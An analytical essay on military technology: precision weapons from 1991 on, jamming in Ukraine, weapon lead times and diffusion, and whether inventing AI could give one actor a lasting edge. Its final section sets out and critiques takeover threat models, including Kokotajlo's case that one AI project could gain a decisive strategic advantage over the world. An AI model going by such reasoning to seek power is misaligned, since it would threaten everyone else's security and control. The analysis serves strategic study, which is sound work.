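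Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* objected that the auditors had given the impression that stealthy aircraft and guided weapons did no better than older and cheaper systems. The objection is fair, since even a 41% hit rate is far better than unguided bombs achieved against bridges. The auditors admitted that they could not isolate the contribution of guided weapons. Few aircraft could use laser-guided bombs at the time. According to the same magazine's *The Measure of Airpower*, the Air Force could drop them only from its F-117s, its F-111Fs and one squadron of F-15Es, but by 1998 it had about 450 aircraft equipped to do so.

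As weapons became more accurate, the main limit on bombing became information about targets. Commanders often did not know whether a target had already been destroyed, so they bombed it again. Coalition planners in the 1991 Gulf War listed 21 nuclear, biological and chemical sites, and damage reports showed 16 destroyed. After the war, United Nations inspectors visited more than 60 locations in the search for chemical weapons alone. Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles from mobile launchers throughout the war, and analysts could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single launcher.

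### Biddle and Press on the ground war

The Coalition lost about 240 of its 795,000 troops in the 1991 Gulf War, or fewer than one in 3,000. Most experts had predicted at least ten times as many losses. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) notes that even Israel's very successful army of 1967 lost troops at more than ten times the Coalition's rate. He argues that the Coalition's low losses came from the way skill and technology combined.

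Biddle does not think air power had simply removed the enemy, because about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing. Many Iraqi conscripts surrendered at once, but units of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, fought back. He also doubts that better tanks explain the result. The US Marines mostly had tanks from the 1960s, without the army's modern sights and armour, but lost fewer tanks than the army did.

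Biddle's main example is the battle of 73 Easting, which American armoured cavalry fought in a sandstorm on 26 February. One unit with nine tanks and 12 lighter vehicles hit 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The sand revealed their positions and could not stop a shell. Iraqi forward observers gave no warning, and after weeks of bombing the tank crews had learned to shelter away from their vehicles. When the Americans opened fire, many Iraqis apparently thought it was another air raid.

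The American military had built a very detailed computer model of this battle. Biddle used it to see what would have happened if the Iraqis had avoided two of their errors, or if the Americans had lacked some of their advantages.

| Simulated battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in and have warning | almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in but have no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis have warning but do not dig in | about 2 |
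| Iraqis have warning but do not dig in; Americans have no thermal sights | 39 |
| Both Iraqi errors; Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| Both Iraqi errors; Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| Both Iraqi errors; American formation is strung out | more than 25 |

Thermal sights, which show heat through dust and darkness, were of little use against a defender who made neither error, because the Americans could not see well-hidden tanks at long range. Correcting only one error hardly helped the Iraqis, since the Americans could still use their technology to exploit the other. Biddle later developed this interaction between skill and technology into a general theory in *Military Power*.

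The political scientist Daryl Press replied that either technology or skill was enough to produce the one-sided result, and that neither was necessary. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, describes the two battles behind this argument. In the Burqan oil field, Marines with older equipment beat an Iraqi attack without loss, which suggested that skill was enough. At Wadi Al Batin, the Iraqis fought at close range, where American thermal sights mattered less, but still could not stop the newest American tanks. Press took this to show that technology was enough.

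Biddle answers that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi Al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored between four and 11 hits at point-blank range, so the Iraqis there were not skilled either. They still destroyed four American tanks by hitting the thinner armour at the side or back.

Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions. Press is probably right that the Coalition would have won easily with either advantage alone. Biddle's explanation of why so few Coalition soldiers died is more convincing, though it relies on a simulation of one battle in which the corrected Iraqi defence fights as well as American troops would. Either way, guided weapons do not pass the test for a decisive technology in 1991. Iraq had no ally and no working air force, and it would very probably have lost to a coalition with only ordinary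 bombs, though with heavier losses on both sides.

### Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to make it withdraw its forces from Kosovo, and about a third of the bombs and missiles were guided. The Yugoslav army spread out, hid its vehicles in woods and villages, and built dummy tanks and guns. It protected one bridge by stretching plastic sheeting across the river nearby, and NATO pilots bombed the sheeting repeatedly. NATO at first claimed about 120 tanks and later reported hits on 93, but its investigators found only 14 wrecks. (NATO argued that the Yugoslavs had towed others away.)

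In May 1999 an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The bombs hit the building the planners had targeted, but the planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency.

Even so, Yugoslavia gave in, and NATO lost no one in combat. Historians disagree about how much the bombing of power stations and bridges contributed, compared with the threat of an invasion and Russia's refusal to help. Malkasian notes in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that a substantial Kosovar force was also fighting on the ground, but that Americans still concluded they could achieve their goals largely from the air. Although Yugoslavia was small, isolated and far weaker than NATO, Kosovo may be the best case for guided weapons having been decisive, because several NATO governments might have abandoned a campaign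 that killed many more civilians.

Guided weapons then brought quick victories in Afghanistan and Iraq. In 2001, American special forces directed bombs onto Taliban positions in support of Afghan militias, and Kabul fell in about five weeks. About two-thirds of the bombs and missiles used in Iraq in 2003 were guided, and Baghdad fell in three weeks. But accurate bombs were much less useful against insurgents, whom American forces often could not identify or find, and the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

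### Jamming in Ukraine

None of these opponents could do much to disrupt GPS, but Russia could. A GPS signal reaches the ground with a power of about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. With a clear line of sight, a 10-watt jammer 10 kilometres away delivers more than 200,000 times as much. Military receivers can pick out a signal much weaker than the noise around it, but strong enough jamming still overwhelms them.

Excalibur is an American artillery shell with satellite guidance. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, reported in 2014 that it was 97% reliable and accurate to within 10 metres in tests. Ukraine began using it in 2022. Daniel Patt, a defence analyst, told the US Congress in 2024 that about 70% of the shells had hit their targets at first but only 6% did six weeks later, once the Russians had adapted their jamming. The Washington Post obtained internal Ukrainian assessments showing similar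 problems with several satellite-guided weapons, including rockets from the HIMARS launcher, and reported that Ukraine had stopped using some types.

The United States also gave Ukraine JDAM kits, which turn ordinary bombs into satellite-guided ones. Within months, American officials were worried about jamming, according to leaked documents discussed in RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*. A jammed JDAM can fall back on its inertial system, which should keep it within about 30 metres if the bomb starts with a good fix and does not fly for too long. By the formula above, increasing the CEP from 10 metres to 30 raises the number of bombs needed from four to 30. Jamming probably reduces an artillery shell's accuracy more, because the shell's instruments have to start working after the shock of firing.

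Several changes restored some accuracy. Manufacturers updated the weapons' software, and Ukraine attacked known jammers before using satellite-guided weapons nearby. In 2024 the US Air Force ordered seekers that let a JDAM home in on jammers. Laser-guided weapons still worked, although someone had to see the target. Antennas with several elements also helped, because they can combine the elements' signals to cancel out anything coming from a jammer's direction. In principle, seven elements can block six jammers. Russia used such antennas on its own satellite-guided bombs and added more elements as Ukraine's jamming improved.

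If Patt's figures are right, Excalibur's advantage lasted weeks. The advantage of satellite guidance as a whole lasted much longer because the United States had used it for two decades against countries that could not jam it well.

### How precision spread

In 1991 the United States and a few allies had nearly all the world's precision-guided bombs. Other countries studied the Gulf War closely. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), Chinese military writers concluded that warfare had undergone a revolution and that the services needed to fight together. They paid less attention to the training that Biddle emphasised. China later built a large force of accurate missiles.

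Cheap satellite receivers and electronics let poorer countries acquire precision-guided weapons too. In September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil installations and briefly stopped about half the country's oil production. The United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. In January 2020 Iran openly fired ballistic missiles at an American base in Iraq and hit several individual buildings. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, have used missiles and drones against ships in the Red Sea since 2023. Russia has attached wings and guidance kits to thousands of old bombs.

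The American lead therefore lasted 20 to 30 years, depending on the weapon and the opponent, much longer than any other advantage in these cases against a capable enemy. But the Soviet Union, the one country that might have matched it quickly, collapsed at the end of 1991.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and missile forces on 13 June 2025. On 22 June, seven American B-2 bombers dropped 14 satellite-guided bombs, each weighing 13.6 tonnes, on the uranium enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. American officials said the bombs aimed at Fordow, which is deep inside a mountain, had gone down its ventilation shafts as planned. As in 1991, it was harder to know what the attack had achieved than to hit the aiming point. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at only months, while the Pentagon later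 put it at up to two years. International inspectors could not establish what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel during the twelve days of fighting. The United States helped defend Israel with its THAAD system, which destroys ballistic missiles near the end of their flight, and by most estimates used 100 to 150 interceptors.

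The United States went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. In 39 days, it fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles, more than 1,000 air-launched cruise missiles, and between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriot interceptors, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimates reported by Fox News. A ceasefire followed, but fighting had resumed by July. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* reports that Iranian missiles caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but did not reduce the Coalition's operations. Iran was launching fewer missiles than before the ceasefire. The strikes may have destroyed much of its missile force, or Iran may have been saving what it had left.

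Nobody outside the American government knows exactly how many interceptors remained. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports CSIS estimates that 759 to 827 Patriots were left in late July, about a third of the number before the war, and 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors, down from 452. By these figures, the United States had used between 38% and 48% of its THAAD stock. CNN estimated that it had used nearly 80% of its THAAD interceptors and half of its Patriots, according to Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026).

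Low stocks force a defender to take more risks. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying a missile and a battery fires two at each target. If the two chances are independent, 4% of the missiles get through. With 800 interceptors, the defender can engage 400 missiles, and 16 get through. If the defender fires only one at each target, it can engage 800 missiles, but 160 get through.

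These shortages may already have affected American decisions. Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 25 July that President Trump had shelved plans to escalate the war, partly because of the shortage of interceptors. However, analysts told ABC News in August that the United States could still fight a full-scale war with Iran (*Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026)). Most were more worried about a war with China, which would need many of the same weapons.

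Even with more money, the US cannot replace the missiles quickly. The US Army awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion in late July, Army Times (2026) reported. But CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that Tomahawk, THAAD and Patriot stocks will take at least three years to return to prewar levels, and stocks of the Navy's main interceptors about two. In September, *Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal* (Watkins, 2026) still warned of critical shortages.

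## How long new weapons took to reach the battlefield in numbers

American manufacturers need years to replace even missiles they already know how to make, and new weapons have often taken longer. Lead time is the period from a working demonstration to use in numbers large enough to affect a campaign. A working demonstration is the first test in which the weapon or a close prototype does its basic job. The table also gives the dates of first combat use, which may involve only a handful of weapons, and of settled doctrine, when a force trains its people in an agreed way of using the weapon.

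| Weapon | Working demonstration | First combat use | Large numbers | Settled doctrine | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim gun | 1884 | 1887 | 1904–14 | about 1916–18 | 20–30 years |
| British tank | early 1916 | Sept 1916 | Nov 1917 | 1918 with infantry, after 1940 for armoured divisions | just under 2 years |
| British air-defence radar | Feb 1935 | autumn 1939 | autumn 1939 | 1940 | 4½ years |
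| Me 262 jet fighter | July 1942 | July 1944 | early 1945, barely | never | 2½ years |
| V-2 | Oct 1942 | Sept 1944 | autumn 1944 | never | 2 years |
| Proximity fuze, US Navy | Jan 1942 | Jan 1943 | about the end of 1943 | 1944 | 2 years |
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | Aug 1945 | 1950–51 | mid-1950s | 5–6 years |
| Polaris missile | July 1960 | never (first patrol Nov 1960) | 1962–67 | early 1960s | 2½–7 years |
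| Laser-guided bomb | 1965 | 1968 | 1972 | by 1991 | 7 years |
| F-35 fighter | 2000 (demonstrator) or 2006 | 2018 | about 2020 | still changing | 13–20 years |

The dates when a weapon became available in large numbers and had a settled doctrine are partly a matter of judgement. The atomic bomb's lead time was three weeks if two bombs were enough to matter, but about six years if it took the 400 that American planners wanted.

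The doctrine for using a new weapon usually came last. British radar is the main exception, because the Royal Air Force began practising ground-controlled interceptions in 1936, before it had a working chain of stations. By the summer of 1940, its controllers had made many of their mistakes in exercises.

### Wartime and peacetime programmes

The tank, the Me 262, the V-2 and the proximity fuze each took about two to two and a half years to go from demonstration to deployment in numbers during a world war. Most of that time was spent fixing faults, setting up production and training crews. These lead times look short partly because programmes that needed five years missed the war. The United States ordered the B-36 bomber in 1941 to reach Germany from North America, and it first flew in August 1946.

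In peacetime, new weapons also had to wait until governments wanted them and would pay for them. European armies bought few Maxim guns for years after Hiram Maxim showed them the weapon. The laser-guided bomb appeared during the Vietnam War, but for most of the time between its first combat use and 1972, the United States was not regularly bombing North Vietnam, where the bomb would have been most useful.

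Polaris is the best evidence that a peacetime programme can move quickly. The US Navy began developing the missile at the end of 1956 and sent the first submarine armed with it on patrol less than four years later. The Navy saved time by accepting a shorter range than it wanted in the first version and by lengthening an attack submarine already under construction instead of waiting for a new design.

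American programmes now take almost three times as long. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 43 major programmes that had delivered a first usable capability took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, from their official start. Another 17 that had not yet done so were expected to average 149 months. The true average is probably longer, because these figures exclude six programmes with no current delivery date. They also cover only the time until the first units can use a weapon, which may be years before it is available in large numbers.

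The auditors blame delays on immature technology, faulty software, poor test results and the practice of finalising requirements years before a weapon is built. The Pentagon has a faster route, meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. The F-15EX fighter, an update of a 1970s design, started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years.

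### How fast states adopt weapons

*Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) measures how long other states take to adopt a weapon after the first user. Its dataset covers 29 technologies from 1816 to 2023, in seven groups: small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, fighter aircraft, combat helicopters and armed drones. For each year, it records whether a state has not yet adopted a technology (0), is using it (1), or has replaced it with something better in the same group (9). Prototypes do not count as adoption. France, for example, scores 0 for breech-loading artillery until 1876, 1 from 1877, and 9 from 1898, when it adopted a gun with a mechanism to absorb the recoil.

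Adoption of new weapons typically follows an S-curve, with a few early users, then a rush, then some stragglers. Only Prussia and a few allies had breech-loading rifles until Prussia beat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. By 1870 almost every state had them. A smaller share of states adopted tanks and aircraft, probably because small countries could not afford them.

A state's adoption lag is the time it took to adopt a weapon after the weapon was first adopted anywhere. Germany, for example, adopted the new type of artillery in 1904, six years after France. Even the leading countries have average lags of five to ten years, because no country was first every time.

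Hariri and Wingender then looked for what shortens the lag. Richer and more powerful states adopted weapons about four or five years sooner than others. When they compared each state with itself at other times, only two factors clearly mattered. States adopted a technology about two and a half years sooner if they fought a war in the decade after it appeared, and about three years sooner if a neighbour adopted it in that decade. The effect of war is a little hard to interpret because some of those states may have adopted the weapon before going to war.

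The dataset also offers some of the best evidence that technology matters a good deal. In 103 wars between states, counting draws as half a win, attackers with more advanced arms than their target won 89% of the time, and attackers with less advanced arms won 50%. The gap shrinks from 39 percentage points to 29 after allowing for which side had more people, industry and military resources. Some of the remaining gap may be due to attackers picking weak targets.

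However, the measure of advanced arms counts how many of the 29 technologies a state has adopted, so it reflects a broad lead built up over decades and is weak evidence about the effect of any one new weapon. It gives a state with ten tanks the same score as one with ten thousand, and it leaves out ships, ballistic missiles, radar and nuclear weapons.

### Whether copying has become harder

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that how fast an innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. A cheap innovation that fits existing habits spreads quickly, and its inventor gains little. Rich states can copy an expensive one that requires little reorganisation. If an innovation is cheap but disruptive, new organisations may adopt it while older ones refuse. Suicide bombing, for instance, costs very little, and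 newer groups took it up, but long-established ones such as the Provisional IRA did not.

The inventor keeps its lead longest when an innovation is both expensive and disruptive. Britain completed the first flat-decked aircraft carrier in 1918, but the United States and Japan were the first to learn to fight with carriers in large groups, and hardly any other country has managed it since. The Soviet Union instead put much of its effort into submarines and missiles that could sink carriers.

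Horowitz's theory also fits the events of 1940, since France had tanks but had not reorganised its army around them. The theory's weakness is that it is much easier to judge how disruptive an innovation was after seeing who struggled with it.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, dispute Horowitz's claim that copying a particular technology is not especially difficult. They argue that an imitator benefits from someone else's invention only if it already has most of the necessary industry and the inventor's knowledge spreads easily. Both conditions held around 1900, when a good shipyard could build a dreadnought once its designers had the idea. Modern weapons are much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, and the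 F-35 had 5.6 million by 2015.

Stolen blueprints leave out much of the knowledge needed to make so many parts work together, because it lies in the experience of engineering teams. Andrea and Mauro Gilli compare Germany's answer to the battleship *Dreadnought*, which took 34 months, with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in about 2017, roughly 12 years later, and the Gillis still consider the J-20 inferior.

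The argument is convincing for fighters and submarines, but its forecast that China would not catch up soon looks less likely to hold than it did in 2019. China has since built hundreds of J-20s, and in December 2024 it flew two new tailless combat aircraft. It is hard to know how good any of these aircraft are.

A weapon that is hard to copy may still be easy to counter. The Gillis accept that countermeasures can cancel the benefit of an innovation, though they note that a country that wants to use air power itself still needs aircraft. Russia made most Excalibur shells miss without having to copy them. Greater complexity should therefore make a weapon's advantage last longer only when the opponent needs the same weapon or when the countermeasure is also complex.

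### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

Most drones are much easier to copy than a stealth fighter. On 7 March 2024 Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, reported that some Russian attack drones were trailing a thin optical fibre back to their pilots. Jamming does not affect a signal inside a fibre. Molloy writes in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* that the Ukrainians had reproduced the idea a week later.

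Fibre-optic drones took much longer to arrive in numbers. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that it had made one in 2022, but that a 500-metre spool of cable cost $1,000. Fibre production expanded only in 2024 and 2025, so the lead time from that first drone was two or three years, no shorter than the tank's. Interceptor drones, which attack other drones, were a little faster. A Ukrainian unit first destroyed a fixed-wing drone with one in February 2024, and Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in 2025.

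Changes to an existing drone take much less time. Major modifications to Ukraine's long-range drones take four to six weeks. In 2023 small attack drones mostly used radio bands around 868 and 915 megahertz, but by 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. A jammer that spreads the same power over 900 megahertz instead of 30 delivers only a thirtieth as much at any one frequency. Some drones also switch frequency in flight or keep following a target after losing contact with the pilot, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025).

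In *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front*, Mukhina (2026) reported in September that Russian drones would soon carry 20-element antennas to protect their satellite navigation from jamming.

Russia's jet-powered attack drones gave it a longer advantage. Nearly half were getting past Ukraine's defences at the beginning of summer 2026, and on 6 October *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* (Mukhina, 2026) still put the share at nearly half. By 3 December, a Ukrainian General Staff report cited in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) put interceptions at 77.4%. The share getting through had therefore roughly halved, to about 23%, though a single official report may not be typical.

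According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, Maria Berlinska, who runs a Ukrainian drone training project, told a forum in September that technology at the front can now change within several months. This speed has not yet let either side win. The Institute for the Study of War judges in *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* that Ukraine has regained an overall drone advantage, but that neither army can yet carry out large-scale manoeuvres. It expects Ukraine's advantage to last only until Russian innovation catches up.

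### Why a radio takes weeks and an aircraft takes years

A small drone is made of a few standard parts, so an engineer who wants a new frequency can replace the radio and antenna, load new software and fly the drone that afternoon. A crash costs the team a few hundred dollars. If the new setup works, a unit can try it in combat within days and report what went wrong, and the pilots need little retraining.

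Changing one part of a combat aircraft can affect many others. A new engine may change the aircraft's weight, heat and fuel use. With *n* components, there are *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that might interfere with each other, or 435 pairs for a drone with 30 main parts and about 45 billion for an aircraft with 300,000. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. They test cautiously because a crash can kill the pilot and destroy an aircraft worth $100 million. The F-35's development took more than 9,000 test flights between 2006 and 2018. The manufacturer also needs new tooling and suppliers, and the air force has to train pilots and mechanics.

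Software can also be slow to change. From July 2023 to July 2024 the United States accepted no new F-35s because the software for their upgraded computers was not ready. According to GAO, a new ground control system for GPS satellites, which is largely software, took more than 13 years and $7 billion before the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. Drone software is quick to change because a mistake does little harm and affects few other systems.

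Good organisation also helps new weapons reach the front sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* quotes an account of Ukrainian soldiers, start-ups, volunteers and officials working so closely together that a prototype can reach the front within weeks. A team working in five-week cycles could make about 115 major revisions in the 11 years an average American programme takes. But this approach has produced many incompatible models, which Ukraine is now trying to standardise.

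Hardware limits how quickly even drones can reach the battlefield in numbers. Thousands of drones can receive the same software update, but each also needs motors, magnets and chips from a factory. Nearly all Ukrainian drones depended on Chinese components in the first year of the war. By 2025 the share had fallen to about 38%, but Molloy found that Ukraine still depended almost entirely on China for some parts, including magnets and motors.

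## Whether AI that invents would outrun imitation and countermeasures

Ukraine and Russia modify their drones every few weeks, but neither has gained a lasting lead, because the other side's engineers soon counter each change. Some people expect AGI to end this pattern. They point out that the opponents of past wonder weapons faced only one or a few inventions at a time. Germany could build its own dreadnoughts, and Britain could move its guns to the coast to shoot down V-1s, while the enemy's scientists developed the next weapon no faster than their own scientists worked.

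An AGI that could do research and engineering would develop one weapon after another, along with ways to defeat the opponent's countermeasures. Thousands of copies could work on different problems at once. If only one side had the AGI, the other might still be testing a countermeasure to the first weapon when the third arrived. The side with the AGI would then stay ahead even if each weapon's advantage were short.

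In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this argument about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call it "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its opponents in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it would no longer have to. They compare the sole owner of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, though Cortés also needed tens of thousands of local allies. American wartime science, the closest precedent for a lead in inventing, also gives the argument little support, since Germany would probably have lost anyway.

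Rivals could also counter every future weapon at once by attacking the AI project itself. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to threaten any bid for dominance with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres, and think this threat could keep the peace. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure. They say cyberattacks might not stop a project, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They think bombing would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast.

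### What a lead in research is worth

If the leader is *L* months ahead and AI makes its research *a* times as fast as normal, its lead equals about *a* × *L* months of normal progress.

| Lead | *a* = 1 | *a* = 2 | *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2½ years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| 12 months | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |
| 24 months | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |

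Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI experts in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years after AI begins to outperform people at most tasks.

The follower will presumably get faster too. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead when its research speeds up to *a* times the normal rate. Over the next *L* months the follower still works at the normal rate, so the gap grows to *a* × *L* months of normal research. The follower then reaches the point where the leader's research sped up, and its own research speeds up as well. The gap stays the same size from then on, but the follower can cover it in *L* calendar months. With a six-month lead and *a* = 10, the leader's designs are five years more advanced by normal standards, but the follower can invent anything the leader has today six months later.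 To win a war with this lead, the leader would have to build its weapons and use them within those six months.

Copying shortens the lead further. If copying a result takes half as much research as discovering it, the follower reproduces the leader's results twice as fast as the leader discovers new ones, and catches up in another *L* months.

AI could also speed up countermeasures. Suppose that without AI, the leader brings out an important new weapon every 24 months, and the follower needs 12 months to devise a countermeasure and another 6 to install it. Suppose also that AI helps both sides invent faster but doesn't speed up installation. The average number of weapons the follower cannot yet counter is its response time divided by the interval between new weapons.

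| Research speed | New weapon every | Response takes | Unanswered weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 24 months | 18 months | 0.75 |
| Leader 2×, follower normal | 12 months | 18 months | 1.5 |
| Both 2× | 12 months | 12 months | 1 |
| Leader 10×, follower normal | 2.4 months | 18 months | 7.5 |
| Both 10× | 2.4 months | 7.2 months | 3 |

Because installing takes time, faster research on both sides helps whoever is introducing new weapons. If it took no time, equal speeds would cancel out and the follower would be no worse off than before. But the example favors the leader, because it assumes that the leader's factories can turn out a new weapon every ten weeks and that each weapon needs its own countermeasure.

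### The argument from thirty-year leads

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to estimate how large a lead one AI project would need to be able to take over the world. He accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and put the chance that one project could get far enough ahead at 30% or more. Many people had thought such gradual progress ruled this out.

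Kokotajlo argues from history that, on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Germany in 1939 would probably have beaten every country of 1910 combined. If AI made technology advance 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years would be equivalent to one of 30 years. Technology companies sometimes lead their rivals by about a year.

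Kokotajlo argues that one project can get ahead of every rival without inventing more than the rest of the world put together, if everyone keeps some discoveries secret. In a world with ten projects, nine might each make 10 discoveries a year, publish five and keep five, while the tenth makes 12, publishes five and keeps seven. After a year there are 50 public discoveries, so the tenth project can use 57 and each of the others 55. The tenth made only 12 of the 102 discoveries, but it is ahead of each rival by two, and its lead grows every year.

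But if the other nine pooled their secrets, they would have 95 discoveries to its 57. Kokotajlo thinks such a coalition would be difficult because AI research depends on a few talented people talking to each other. He adds that a successful coalition would be another project that could win. That is a large concession, since a coalition of many countries is a very different winner from one company or state.

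The other difficulty is that technology leaks. Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from going abroad and failed. Kokotajlo expects AI projects to leak less than whole economies, and does not expect spying to speed up as much as research does. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. However, spies at Los Alamos could only pass on the scientists' work, while spies who steal a trained AI model would also get the system that does the inventing.

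Kokotajlo's own example of how this might happen mistakenly equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead equals 30 years of progress only if research is 60 times faster than normal.

Kokotajlo's comparison with 1910 also gives Germany more than a lead in research, because it goes back in time with its factories, fuel and trained army. An AI project 30 years ahead would at first have only the designs. A popular comparison with the 1991 Gulf War has the same problem. The Coalition's technology was supposedly 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's, but the Coalition had spent those decades building the equipment and training people to use it. Hariri and Wingender's results are limited in the same way because they concern attackers who were already better armed.

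### How much AI speeds up research now

The most detailed measurement of *a* comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

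Other analyses of the data give anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the main estimate, AI alone would therefore have raised the speed to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times normal, so a six-month lead would be equivalent to about ten months.

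This is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. This is a small example of the hoarding that Kokotajlo described.

The speed may not stay near 2. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It is naive because it assumes that each improvement in AI keeps making the next one easier to find.

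Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credits AI with some of the company's recent progress. In late November he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark is weaker evidence than a measurement. Even if AI helps a lot, overall progress may not speed up, because new improvements get harder to find.

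Doing well-defined tasks faster is also different from having new ideas. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica thinks it is unclear how far the results apply to more complex work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

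All of this evidence is about AI research, where most experiments run on computers and give results quickly. None of it covers weapons research, and *a* could be much closer to 1 for a new submarine than for a new training method.

### Cyberattacks and cryptography in 2026

AI that invents should gain an advantage in software before submarines, because cyberattacks and software patches don't need a factory. The example of a wonder weapon that Mitre gave the Senate in 2025 was also a cyber capability.

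In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Its programme, Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software.

This is only a partial test of the argument, because Anthropic used the model to help defenders. A government preparing an attack would have kept the model secret and collected flaws to use all at once. That might have done great damage, and nobody knows how much of it the victim could have repaired in time.

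The most serious discovery so far is in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps internet traffic secret and proves who sent it. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, disclosed that each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers.

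At least two companies made this discovery at about the same time, so neither had much of a lead. The countermeasure was also ready before the weakness was discovered, because cryptographers had spent years preparing the new standards for a different threat. But as in the last row of the second table, the delay comes mainly from installing the countermeasure. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew exactly what was wrong, did not expect to finish switching until the first half of 2027, and most organisations will presumably take longer.

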